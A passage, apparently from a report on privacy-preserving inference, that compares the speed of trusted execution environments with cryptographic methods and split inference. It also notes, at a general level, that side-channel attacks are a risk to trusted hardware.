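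### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that Google now uses for Gboard, can decrypt the phone's input and run the whole network with much less delay than cryptographic methods. Cunningham reports that language models run 2 to 3 times slower with trusted hardware, 8 to 50 times slower with secure computation between several parties, and 100 to 1,000 times slower with homomorphic encryption. Cunningham's own split system, which sends readable features, is 3 to 5 times slower than an unprotected cloud service. These are rough ranges from different systems, but they suggest that trusted hardware could match the speed of split inference while hiding the features.

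The user has to trust the hardware's maker in return. Seo and colleagues point out that these systems are open to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers the data from signs such as timing or memory use. If the sealed area fails, the attacker may get the complete photograph, whereas an attacker who breaks into a server holding only noised features still has to overcome the noise.
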